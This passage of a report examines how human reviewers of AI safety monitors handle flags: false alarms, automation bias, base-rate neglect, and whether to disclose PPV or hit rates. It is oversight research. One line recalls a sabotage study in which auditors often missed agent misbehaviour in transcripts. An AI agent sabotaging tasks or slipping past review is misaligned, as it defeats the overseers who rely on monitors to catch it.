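These students generally acted on more alarms than exact matching predicts. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

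When the two errors do unequal harm, the best policy may change, but it still treats every flag the same way. An overseer should act on every flag if ignoring a real case does more than (1 − q)/q times as much harm as responding to a false one. For the invented monitor, that threshold is about 11, and above it reviewers should investigate all 1,089 flags. A reviewer who matched PPV would open a random 8.3% of them, or 90 flags, and find only about 7 of the 90 real cases. Reviewers without time for every flag would do better to start with the highest scores than to choose at random.

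### When people can check

Overseers of AI can usually look at the evidence before they act, which greatly changes their behaviour. In the second experiment, 80 students could run a check that took about eight seconds and always revealed the truth, and the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, students checked most alarms, and none ignored 90% or more.

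At a PPV of 10%, students checked alarms more often than was best for their scores. A check earned on average 0.4 points more than ignoring the alarm, but it took eight seconds away from the arithmetic task. Students in the first experiment had completed an order worth 1.5 points about every ten seconds in that task, so eight seconds of checking meant losing over a point. At a PPV of 90%, by contrast, Manzey and colleagues found that students often acted on alarms without checking. Ignoring an alarm at a PPV of 10% carried the same chance of error as acting on one at 90%, but students seemed to mind a possible miss more than a possible false alarm.

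Making the check longer had little effect. In the third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding to the workload had a larger effect. When the fourth experiment added another task, students in the group with a PPV of 10% ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 30%, checking remained the most common response.

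These findings suggest that reviewers with enough time will check most flags even if few are right, and that reviewers with other urgent work will start to ignore flags. But the students worked in blocks of about 13 minutes, and their checks always gave the right answer. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on an agent transcript and still get it wrong, as the auditors in the sabotage study described earlier often did. After months of slow and inconclusive checks, reviewers may stop checking as often.

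### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance on silence

Meyer's theory predicts that false alarms don't affect how much people rely on an alarm's silence, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's 2006 technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which preceded their 2007 journal article, found that they do. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a fault, and a fourth group's missed 32 faults but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

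False alarms reduced compliance. After a true alarm, students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm. They eventually agreed with 93% of true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first. Misses did not reduce compliance, and students in the miss group responded in 0.37 seconds. Students also detected faults less well with the false-alarm system than with no alarm. Their own d' was 2.04 with the false-alarm system, 2.61 with the one that missed faults and 3.03 with no alarm.

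Dixon and colleagues measured reliance on silence by how well students tracked the target before any alarm or fault occurred in a trial. Someone who trusts the silence doesn't have to watch the gauge and can track better. The false-alarm group tracked significantly worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even though neither system ever missed a fault. So false alarms weakened reliance on silence as well as compliance.

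The paper concludes that false alarms do more harm than misses. This holds for detecting faults, but the evidence on tracking is weaker. Tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm system and 182 with the miss-prone one, but each group had only about eight students and the difference was not statistically significant. The false-alarm system also sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students had good reason to glance at the gauge early and prepare for the next alarm.

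Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found the opposite effect on the second task. Student pilots steered while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. When the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less but steered better.

The explanation is probably that the two studies varied their alarms in different ways. Dixon and colleagues compared a perfect alarm with one that had extra false alarms and no fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe in effect lowered a threshold, which raised false alarms from 10 to 16 but cut misses from 10 to 4. By these counts, PPV fell only from 78% to 72%, while NPV rose from 71% to 82%. Silence had become more reliable, so pilots could rely on it more, as Meyer's theory predicts.

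Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms weakened reliance on silence, but they used a different measure. In their first experiment, students relied on silence by leaving a container alone after a green light. They had no gauge to watch, so a loss of trust could show up only as a decision to rework a container that the alarm had passed. Dixon and colleagues could detect a small shift of attention that led to no action. Manzey's experiments also changed PPV and NPV together, and silence was most reliable in the groups with the most false alarms, which could have masked an effect.

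False alarms may reduce reliance on silence by damaging people's general opinion of a system more than misses do, since people notice a false alarm as soon as they check it but may never notice a miss. This can't be the whole explanation, because false alarms also reduced reliance in an experiment where misses were just as easy to notice. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit with the help of a red or green cue on every trial, and learned after each trial whether they had answered correctly. Students relied on the green cues when the red ones had a PPV of 95%, but hardly at all when it was 75%, although the green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Raising NPV from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance, but with only 15 students per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

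Learning about a few misses can make people much more cautious about relying on a monitor's silence, but only if they have time to act on their caution. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked none of the green lights when NPV was 98% but about 40% of them when it was 93%. In the fourth experiment, with the extra task, participants checked only about 9% when NPV was 93%.

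### Security alerts and colonoscopies

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested the effect of false alarms on a task that resembles reviewing an AI monitor's flags. In the 2023 study, 52 volunteers at a university, including computing students, played junior security analysts. Each reviewed 50 alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided which alarms to escalate to a senior analyst. They could consult a guide to telling real attacks from harmless causes such as a virtual private network. They got no feedback and no information about how often the alarms were right.

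In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The paper calls these percentages false alarm rates, but they are shares of alarms, not of harmless events, so PPV was 50% in the first group and 14% in the second.

The second group did not ignore the alarms. Its members took about 40% longer than the first group (a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4) and escalated a median of 86% of true alarms, compared with 83% in the first group. But the second group's average was lower (69% against 78%), and each of its members saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could have missed a moderate decline in escalation.

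The median share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second. True alarms were much rarer in the second group, which alone would produce most of this drop, though the paper presents it as a decline in the analysts' accuracy. The average results imply that the first group escalated about 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones. At those rates, an analyst with 7 true and 43 false alarms would escalate about 5 true and 12 false ones, so only 31% of their escalations would be correct. The second group escalated about 23% of its false alarms, slightly less than the first, and overall correctness was almost identical (76% and 75%). False alarms took up the analysts' time and gave the senior analysts more false cases to review, but there is little sign that they impaired judgement.

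A hospital study found a more serious consequence. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,047 colonoscopies, in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some doctors' screens showed marks from one of two AI detectors. Both detectors caught every lesion when tested without a doctor, but their false positive rates were 3.2% and 0.6%, apparently counted per frame of video.

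| | No detector | 3.2% false positives | 0.6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Rate of removing tissue that was not a true lesion | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Doctors gained nothing from the detector with more false alarms, even though it could find every lesion. Chung and colleagues suggest that the cry-wolf effect may be responsible. But doctors removed more harmless tissue with this detector than with none, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had ignored its marks. Distraction may explain the result at least as well. This detector produced ten times as many false marks as the other one that lasted between a tenth of a second and a second, long enough to catch the eye. The two detectors may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the false positive rate.

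### Automation bias

The cry-wolf effect makes people trust a machine less, while automation bias makes them let its verdict stand when they should overrule it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment on more than 1,300 Greek teachers, published in June 2026. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

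Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often whether or not they thought AI had assigned them. When a grade was too harsh, they were significantly less likely to correct it if they thought it came from AI. Monash Business School reports that this widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%, but its account doesn't define that measure. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

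A harsh grade resembles a flag, since both find fault with someone's work. If the comparison holds, reviewers may be slower to overturn a filter's decision when it wrongly blocks a user than when it wrongly lets one through. But the teachers judged a grade without knowing the AI's record, whereas the students in the alarm experiments had seen many of the system's errors. That could explain why the teachers deferred to the AI and the students often did not.

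People can rely too little on a good monitor and too much on a poor one, and experience does not always correct this. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products by length with the help of an alarm. They designed one alarm to be better than the students at this task (with a d' of 2.6) and another to be worse (1.05). Students relied too little on the better alarm, but feedback after each decision reduced this error. They also followed the worse alarm when they should have trusted their own judgement, and feedback did not stop them.

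Alarms that are usually right can also make people careless. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students responded correctly to 98% of alarms when PPV was 10%, but to only 87% when it was 90%. They checked fewer alarms when PPV was 90%, and so acted on more false ones.

### Which errors predict which behaviour

These experiments support the following predictions about overseers. The predictions about flags are firmer than those about silence, because researchers disagree about how much false alarms affect reliance on silence.

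| Overseer's experience | Likely response to flags | Likely response to silence |
|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms, no way to check | Ignores most flags or acts on an arbitrary share | Relies on it if misses seem rare |
| Many false alarms, quick checks and time to spare | Checks most flags, at the expense of other work | May also watch unflagged activity |
| Many false alarms, heavy workload | Responds late or ignores more flags | Checks little |
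| Few false alarms | Often acts without checking | Relies on it unless misses come to light |
| Known misses | Complies about as much as before | Checks more, if there is time |
| No experience of the monitor's errors | May let a wrong verdict stand, especially a harsh one | Little direct evidence |

The row on known misses will rarely apply to AI monitors in ordinary use. In most of these experiments, participants learned about misses from feedback or stated counts, which overseers rarely get. An overseer may therefore keep relying on the monitor's silence, even if its hit rate is poor, until an audit or an incident reveals the misses.

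Overseers can also move from one row to another. A user who supervises an agent and rarely gets a flag may at first accept the monitor's verdicts, much as the teachers did, but may start to dismiss them after several consecutive false alarms.

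## Whether base-rate errors carry over to people who oversee AI

Overseers who have checked many flags have some idea of how often flags are right. New overseers may have only the monitor's error rates, so they have to calculate or guess the PPV. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people do this badly, but most of the evidence comes from written problems about diseases and professions. It is less certain that people make the same mistakes when they supervise an AI system.

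### Three routes to a wrong PPV

An overseer who knows the invented monitor's hit rate (90%), its false alarm rate (1%) and the base rate (1 in 1,000) could still misjudge a flag in at least three ways.

| Error | Reasoning | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 of the 1,089 flags are right | 8.3% |
| Taking the hit rate for the PPV | the monitor flags 90 of 100 bad transcripts | 90% |
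| Ignoring the base rate | a flag is 90 times as likely for a bad transcript as for a harmless one, so the odds are 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
| Taking overall accuracy for the PPV | the monitor is right about 98,991 of 100,000 transcripts | 98.99% |

Someone who mistakes the hit rate for the PPV confuses the chance that a bad transcript gets flagged with the chance that a flagged transcript is bad. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common bad cases are. Someone who ignores the base rate completely and starts from even odds would answer 98.9%. Partial neglect gives lower answers, such as 48% for someone who reasons as if 1 transcript in 100 were bad. The accuracy error is easy to make when a report has a single headline figure, such as "99% accurate", and the reader applies it to each verdict.

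These errors need different remedies. An overseer who confuses the hit rate with the PPV needs to see the PPV. Overseers can't misuse overall accuracy if the report leaves it out. But adding the base rate will do little for someone who reads it and then underweights it.

People who ignore the base rate would trust the invented monitor's flags far too much and its silences somewhat too little. Starting from even odds, they would put the chance that a silence is right at 90.8%, when it is really 99.99%.

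### The classic experiments

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described base-rate neglect in 1973. In their best-known experiment, participants read personality sketches and judged whether each person was a lawyer or an engineer. Participants were told that the pool was either 70% lawyers or 70% engineers, but this barely influenced their judgements, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *What is Base rate neglect In Behavioral Economics?* It should have made a large difference, because a sketch that justifies a 50% belief that someone is an engineer when 30% of the pool are engineers justifies an 84% belief when 70% are. The experiment is unusually clean evidence of neglect because participants were given no error rates, so they could not have confused a hit rate with a PPV.

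A problem from 1978 is much closer to interpreting a monitor's alert. Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive test result was to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2% if the test never misses a case (the question didn't say whether it does). *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) reports that only 18% got it right.

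Later studies reproduced base-rate neglect, at least to some extent, and Maya Bar-Hillel's 1980 paper on the fallacy is a standard reference. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) uses a common version of the problem, in which a disease affects 15% of people and a test is right 80% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Someone who tests positive has a 41% chance of having the disease, but many people, including doctors, say 80%.

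We can't tell from that answer which error they made, because the hit rate and the overall accuracy are both 80%, and ignoring the base rate also gives 80%. Evidence on the hit-rate error in particular comes from medicine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which physicians gave a test's hit rate as the PPV. Patients made the same mistake about strep throat and heart attacks.

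### Learning the base rate from experience

One reply is that these experiments set people an unnatural task. In ordinary life, people usually learn a base rate by meeting cases one at a time and remembering roughly how often each outcome occurred, rather than by being given a percentage. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1996 that human reasoning is adapted to frequencies of this kind, and 56% of their participants solved the disease problem when it gave counts of people (a later section discusses displaying statistics as counts). The students in the chemical-plant experiments described earlier learned their alarm's PPV reasonably well from practice, which also fits this view.

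Esponda and colleagues tested whether experience also corrects people who are told the error rates at the start. Participants in a laboratory faced the 15% and 80% problem, in more neutral wording, for 200 rounds. In each round they estimated the probability for each signal and then saw the truth, and the screen kept a record of all past outcomes. One group knew the two rates from the start, another could learn only from outcomes, and further groups got extra help.

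| What participants knew | Average estimate after 200 rounds (correct answer 41%) |
|---|---|
| The rates | 54% |
| The rates, and a message after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| The rates, and a running summary of outcomes | 44% |
| No rates | 46% |
| No rates, but a running summary of outcomes | 41% |

People who knew the rates gave an average first answer of 64%, and after 200 rounds of evidence their error had shrunk by less than half. They ended further from the truth than people who had never seen the rates. This difference is due to participants who completely ignored the base rate at the start and answered 80%. It disappears when Esponda and colleagues exclude them.

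These participants seem to have been confident in a wrong answer and so paid little attention to the evidence against it. In another version of the experiment, people could lock in their answer at any point and skip the remaining feedback. Half of those who knew the rates chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't know the rates. Esponda and colleagues estimate that overconfidence and inattention contributed about equally to the difference in learning.

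Documentation that gives a monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate but not its PPV could leave an overseer with a confident wrong belief that experience corrects only slowly. A short message that the first answer was wrong produced most of the correction, so a new overseer might benefit from guessing the PPV and then seeing the real one.

Learning would be harder for overseers than for participants in some ways and easier in others. Participants saw about 58 positive signals over the 200 rounds and learned the truth each time. A user who supervises one agent may need years to see that many flags, and reviewers sometimes mislabel the cases they check. But overseers' errors may be easier to notice. People can overlook the difference between 80% and 41%, whereas a reviewer who expects 90% of the invented monitor's flags to be right would probably notice within a day or two that 11 in 12 are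 wrong.

Learning from experience also transferred less well to new rates. At the end of the experiment, both groups got a new problem with different rates, which they could all see. This time the people who had known the rates all along came closer to the correct answer. Some of them still neglected the base rate, but this was much more common among those who had learned from outcomes alone. Reviewers who know from experience how often a monitor is right may therefore have little idea what to expect after its threshold or its traffic changes.

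### Students interpreting a classifier

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) examines how twenty known biases might distort how people interpret rules produced by machine learning. It draws its evidence from general psychology and calls for experiments on machine learning itself. Mike and Hazzan carried out such an experiment on base-rate neglect.

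The participants, who were taking introductory courses in machine learning, read a version of the 1978 disease problem with a classifier in place of the test. The classifier detects every photo of a lion but also reports a lion in 5% of photos of other animals. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Participants chose from a list the probability that a photo reported as showing a lion really does.

In the first phase, 39% of the 98 people chose the right answer of about 2%, while 32% chose 95%. In the second phase, 153 other people answered the lion question and an equivalent question, stated in counts, about diseased tomato plants. (The number of people is 174 in the paper's text but 153 in its tables.) This group did somewhat better, with 50% getting the lion question right and 58% the tomato question.

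| Group | Lion question, phase 1 | Lion question, phase 2 | Tomato question, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates in computing, data science and electrical engineering | 39% | 62% | 69% |
| Social science and digital humanities researchers | 62% | 51% | 65% |
| High school computer science teachers | 19% | 26% | 24% |

The teachers did worst, and counts did not help them, so familiarity with computers evidently does not prevent base-rate errors. Many people who got the lion question right in the first phase explained their answer with Bayes' rule, and Mike and Hazzan write that most of the social science and humanities researchers already knew it. Knowledge of probability likely matters more than knowledge of computing. The multiple-choice format may also have inflated the results, because some people could have guessed.

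Mike and Hazzan attribute the 95% answers to base-rate neglect, and ignoring the base rate gives 95.2%. But participants could also have reached 95% by using the detector's overall accuracy (95.005%) or by subtracting the false alarm rate from 100%. Those who mistook the hit rate for the PPV would have answered 100%, but that wasn't an option, so they may have chosen 95% too. The study therefore shows that people learning to build classifiers often greatly overestimate the PPV. It doesn't show which error they made, and no participant had to act on a detection.

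### Patients, dengue fever and a biased adviser

von Felten and colleagues had people use an AI adviser. Forty-six adults in the United Kingdom diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, using ten symptoms that do not clearly point to any one of the three. They read beforehand that the cold is the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

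Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI models. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. They chose the patients so that each model got half of them wrong. Any difference in how participants behaved with the two models would then come from the kind of mistakes, not the number.

Before they saw any advice, participants chose dengue, the rarest disease, less often than the cold, with odds of 0.63 to 1. They chose influenza about as often as the cold. von Felten and colleagues conclude that participants neglected the base rate of influenza but not that of dengue. The unbalanced model's advice then multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over the cold by about twice as much as the balanced model's advice did. The regression results imply that these odds rose from about 0.7 to 1.1 after the unbalanced advice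 and fell from 0.63 to 0.5 after the balanced advice. Over time, participants using the unbalanced model also chose dengue more often before they saw the advice for a patient.

The finding that people did not at first neglect dengue's rarity rules out only complete neglect, because the test was whether participants chose the three diseases equally often. In the same regression, about a quarter of first answers were dengue, which is a lot for a disease with six local cases on the continent. But the patients shown with the balanced model were spread evenly across the three diseases, so the base rates that participants had read did not match the cases they saw. This makes it hard to say how often a good reasoner should have chosen dengue.

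The study also infers neglect from the diagnoses that people chose. Participants did estimate the PPV on a scale from 0 to 100%, but the paper leaves those estimates out as beyond its scope. Other explanations fit the choices too. People may have anchored on the advice, which means that they stayed close to the first answer they saw, and von Felten and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the pattern. They may also have made a fairly sensible inference. If an adviser that seems competent keeps diagnosing dengue, dengue is perhaps common among these patients. A person reasoning this way uses the base rate but has a wrong estimate of it. (Participants did not simply defer to the unbalanced model, and often rejected its advice even when it was right, as their reliance scores show in a later section.)

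Something similar could happen to people who watch a monitor. The invented monitor raises 1,089 flags for every 100 bad transcripts, so someone who believed every flag would think misbehaviour is about 11 times as common as it is. A long run of flags might lead overseers to expect more misbehaviour, even if they started with the right base rate. The risk is probably greatest for people who see flag counts on a dashboard and never open the cases. Reviewers who open the cases learn that most flags are false, but the people in this study, as the paper describes it, were never told the true diagnosis.

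### Whether over-reliance is itself base-rate neglect

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues at the University of Pisa, proposes a broader link between base-rate errors and over-reliance on AI. It treats an AI's suggestion as one piece of evidence, which a rational user would combine with how likely the hypothesis was beforehand. On this account, users over-rely when they judge by the suggestion alone, either because they treat all the possibilities as equally likely at the start or because they mistake the hit rate for the probability that the suggestion is right. For the invented monitor, these errors give the 98.9% and 90% in the first table, respectively.

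Mikhaylova and colleagues draw on older findings that when people are asked how likely an outcome is, they tend to judge how good the evidence is instead. When the evidence is poor, their predictions become less extreme but do not move towards the base rate. If overseers reason this way, a warning that a monitor is unreliable could make them less sure of its flags without giving them a realistic idea of the PPV.

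The workshop paper contains no data. In a follow-up, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on forensic decisions. They report that a person may reason with bias in some cases and not in others, rather than having a stable tendency towards it. If so, an organisation could not solve the problem by selecting unbiased overseers. But even a stable tendency looks erratic over a few cases, so the strength of this finding depends on how many cases each person judged.

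The follow-up also suggests that improving an AI's accuracy alone may make over-reliance worse. The invented monitor shows how this could happen. Raising its hit rate from 90% to 99% lifts the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.0%, but someone who mistakes the hit rate for the PPV would now expect 99% of flags to be right, so their error would grow from about 82 percentage points to 90. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the hit rate at 90% would instead shrink their error to 43 points, because the PPV would rise to 47%.

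Decisions alone are poor evidence for the Pisa account, because several kinds of reasoning lead to the same decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that illustrates this difficulty and that the workshop paper builds on. In it, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the third. Of those who judged the third case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were correct, compared with only 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

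The wrong assessment clearly affected people's judgement, but base-rate neglect is only one possible reason, and anchoring would produce the same result. Participants knew neither how common guilt was among the defendants nor how accurate the AI was, so Bayes' theorem gives no correct answer to compare with their judgements. On the Pisa account, the witness statements could count as the prior information that people ignored, but this uses the term "base rate" loosely. The statements concern one defendant, and people in the classic experiments gave such individual details too much weight.

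It also matters whether people looked at the other evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes users who follow a system without checking easily available contrary evidence from users who know of such evidence and follow the system anyway. A reviewer who confirms a flag without opening the transcript may have a good idea of the PPV but be short of time. In the chemical-plant experiments, students whose alarms were right 90% of the time often acted without checking. That was over-reliance when the alarm was false, but they had practised with the system and seen its true counts, so they were not necessarily neglecting base rates.

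People also can't neglect a figure that nobody has given them. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that Catalan officials use to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't necessarily show that officials trust the system too much, because the 3.2% covers all ratings and the 18% covers only the high-risk ones. Officials may mostly be agreeing with low-risk ratings that are correct. The system also doesn't display the 18%, and Agudo and colleagues think officials probably don't know it.

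To separate these explanations, a study would need a known base rate, the user's estimate before and after seeing the AI's verdict, and a record of whether the user opened the evidence. The Pisa group's proposed interface would collect some of this. It asks users for their own verdict and the probability that it is correct, shows the AI's verdict with the AI's hit rate and false alarm rate, and then calculates the combined probability.

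### How far the evidence reaches AI overseers

| Error | Evidence from people using or interpreting AI | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the hit rate for the PPV | None that separates it from the other errors | Doctors and patients interpreting medical tests |
| Giving the base rate too little weight | Fits the students' answers about the lion detector, and von Felten and colleagues infer it from diagnoses | Strong, especially from the lawyers and engineers |
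| Taking overall accuracy for the PPV | Fits the students' answers, but no direct test | Fits the common answer of 80%, which the other two errors also give |

None of these studies tested working overseers of AI safety monitors. The Catalan officials do oversee an algorithm in their jobs, but it assesses prisoners, and nobody asked them how often they thought it was right. New overseers who get only a hit rate, a false alarm rate and a base rate will probably often overestimate the PPV by a wide margin, since even students of machine learning did. This prediction is much less certain for reviewers who have checked hundreds of flags.

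An organisation could find out which error its overseers make by asking them one question. Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and 10% of cases are bad. Out of 100 flags, how many are right? The correct answer is about 22. Someone who mistakes the hit rate for the PPV will say 50, someone who ignores the base rate will say 71, and someone who answers with the overall accuracy will say 77.

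## Choosing which error statistics to show

New overseers who get only a hit rate and a false alarm rate have to work out what a flag means, and many will get it wrong. An organisation can spare them this calculation by giving overall accuracy or the predictive values, PPV and NPV, instead. Developers usually give the hit rate with either the false alarm rate or the correct rejection rate, the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves unflagged.

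| Disclosure | The invented monitor | A monitor that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.99% | 99.9% |
| Hit rate and correct rejection rate | 90% and 99% | 0% and 100% |
| PPV and NPV | 8.3% and 99.99% | no flags, and 99.9% |

Overall accuracy ranks the useless monitor above the useful one. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use fallible automated aids, notes that accuracy is a weighted average of PPV and NPV. The weights are the shares of flags and silences. Silences make up 98.9% of the invented monitor's outputs, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on NPV and gives very little information about its flags.

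NPV has a similar weakness. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly every unflagged case is free of it however well or badly the monitor works, so an NPV of 99.99% sounds much more impressive than it is. PPV is the only figure in the table that measures how likely a flag is to be correct, which is what a reviewer wants to know when one arrives.

### The drone experiment

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared the three disclosures directly. They analysed data from 60 University of Michigan students, who played operators of a drone swarm. In each ten-second trial, a student had to keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick and report whether a person appeared in any of four photos. The circle and the photos were on separate screens, and switching between them took half a second.

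An automatic detector helped with the photos. It announced "Danger" when it detected a person and otherwise stayed silent. Students could rely on the alert and report a threat, do nothing when the detector was silent, or switch screens and check the photos themselves. They could earn up to 10 points per trial for tracking and 5 for detection.

Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector (d' of 1.5) and 50 with a more reliable one (d' of 3). Threats appeared in 30% of trials. The less reliable detector made 13 hits, 11 false alarms and 2 misses, and the more reliable one made 14 hits, 4 false alarms and 1 miss.

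The researchers divided the students into three groups and gave each group one kind of statistic. They explained how to calculate it, had everyone work through an example, and kept the figures on the screen throughout. In each cell of the table below, the first figure or pair is for the less reliable detector and the second for the more reliable one.

| | Overall accuracy | Hit and correct rejection rates | PPV and NPV |
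|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown | 74%; 90% | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 54% and 92%; 78% and 97% |
| Silences relied on without looking | 47%; 80% | 38%; 60% | 84%; 91% |
| Flags acted on without looking | 32%; 58% | 33%; 55% | 18%; 48% |
| Correct detection decisions | 84%; 90% | 85%; 90% | 86%; 91% |
| Combined score per trial, out of 15 | 10.58; 12.15 | 9.93; 11.38 | 10.97; 12.22 |

Students who knew the predictive values relied on the detector's silence far more than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. They also scored about one point more per trial. The groups did not differ significantly in compliance, detection accuracy or how much they said they trusted the detector.

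The whole advantage came from the tracking task. Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates kept leaving that task to look at photos that the detector had correctly passed. This did not make them noticeably better at detecting threats, and it lowered their tracking scores. The office equivalent would be a reviewer who spends hours on unflagged transcripts and falls behind on other work.

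Du and colleagues attribute the result to how directly each statistic bears on a decision. Students can act directly on the fact that 92% of silences are right, but if they read that the detector correctly passes 69% of harmless scenes, they would have to combine this with the hit rate and the base rate to work out how often a silence is right. They may instead take 69% as the chance that a silence is right. The students who knew only the overall accuracy of 74% had a similar problem, because that figure understated how reliable the silences were.

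Accuracy still did well on the combined score, with Du and colleagues reporting no significant difference between accuracy and the predictive values. This result probably depends on the experiment's high base rate. The detector raised a flag in 48% or 36% of trials, so accuracy carried a fair amount of information about flags as well as silences. The invented monitor's accuracy carries almost no information about flags, because they are only 1.1% of its outputs.

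### What counts as the right amount of reliance

Du and colleagues judge the students' behaviour against the predictive values, which they call "the gold standard of optimal behaviors". They argue that if 92% of silences are right, an operator should rely on 92% of silences and check the other 8%. But this is the probability matching described earlier, applied to checks instead of responses. If the operator chose the 8% at random, they would include only about 8% of the misses.

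The paper applies the same reasoning to an airport scanner whose alarms are right 16% of the time. Leaving aside how serious a missed threat would be, it concludes that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. Sixteen bags picked at random from those 100 would contain, on average, between two and three of the 16 real threats.

The experiment's scoring gives a better standard. Looking at the photos during a silence could gain a student at most 5 points, and only if the detector had missed a threat. That happened in 2 of 26 silences with the less reliable detector and 1 of 32 with the other, so the average gain was less than 0.4 points and 0.2 points respectively. In a pilot study, people lost about 3.7 tracking points per trial when they also had to do the detection task. A student who took a quick look may have lost fewer points than that, but almost certainly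 lost more than 0.4.

Students would therefore have scored best by relying on every silence. The conclusion that predictive values improved reliance still holds, because 84% and 91% are closer to 100% than 38% and 60% are. But although 91% is close to the NPV of 97%, this does not show that students had found the ideal rate, which was 100%.

People in the same group also behaved very differently, which group averages obscure. Schuler, whose supervisor co-wrote the drone study, reanalysed its data person by person. In the second half of the trials with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 students who knew the predictive values relied on at least 90% of silences. Of the 20 who knew the hit and correct rejection rates, 5 did so, while 11 looked at the photos during at least 90% of silences. Hardly anyone matched their reliance on flags to the PPV of 54% either, and 11 of the 20 in the predictive-values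 group checked at least 90% of flags.

Schuler sets out a rule that fits such behaviour better. It assumes that a check always reveals the truth. Write q for the PPV and c for the cost of a check. Let B be the benefit of catching a real case instead of missing it, and H the benefit of correctly dismissing a false alarm instead of acting on it. Checking a flag is then better than ignoring it when

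q × B > c,

and better than acting on it unchecked when

(1 − q) × H > c.

If B and H are equal and a check costs a quarter as much as either, an operator should ignore every flag when the PPV is below 25%, act on every flag when it is above 75%, and check every flag when it is in between. For serious misbehaviour, B is so large compared with a ten-minute check that even the invented monitor's flags are worth checking.

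These conditions include the PPV but not the hit rate, the false alarm rate or overall accuracy. That is a stronger reason to tell reviewers the PPV than the idea that they should match it. But the PPV alone can't determine what reviewers should do, because that depends just as much on how bad each kind of error would be.

### How much of this applies to AI monitors

The base rate is the largest difference between the drone experiment and AI oversight. Students did not know that threats appeared in 30% of trials and had to estimate this rate as they went. With the less reliable detector, someone who mistook the hit rate for the PPV would have been wrong by 33 percentage points, compared with 82 for the invented monitor. Du and colleagues reasonably predict that showing hit and correct rejection rates does more harm when bad cases are rare, but they did not test this or whether people use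 those rates better when they also know the base rate.

The experiment's clearest effect was also on what students did when the detector raised no flag. This matters less for AI monitors, because few overseers are tempted to read a large share of 98,911 unflagged transcripts. Overseers mainly need help deciding how to respond to flags, and the results on that are inconclusive. Students who knew the PPV of the less reliable detector acted on 18% of its flags without looking, compared with 33% of those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. One would expect a difference in this direction if people know that almost half the flags are false. But with 20 students per group, it could easily be due to chance, and the study could have missed a real effect of that size.

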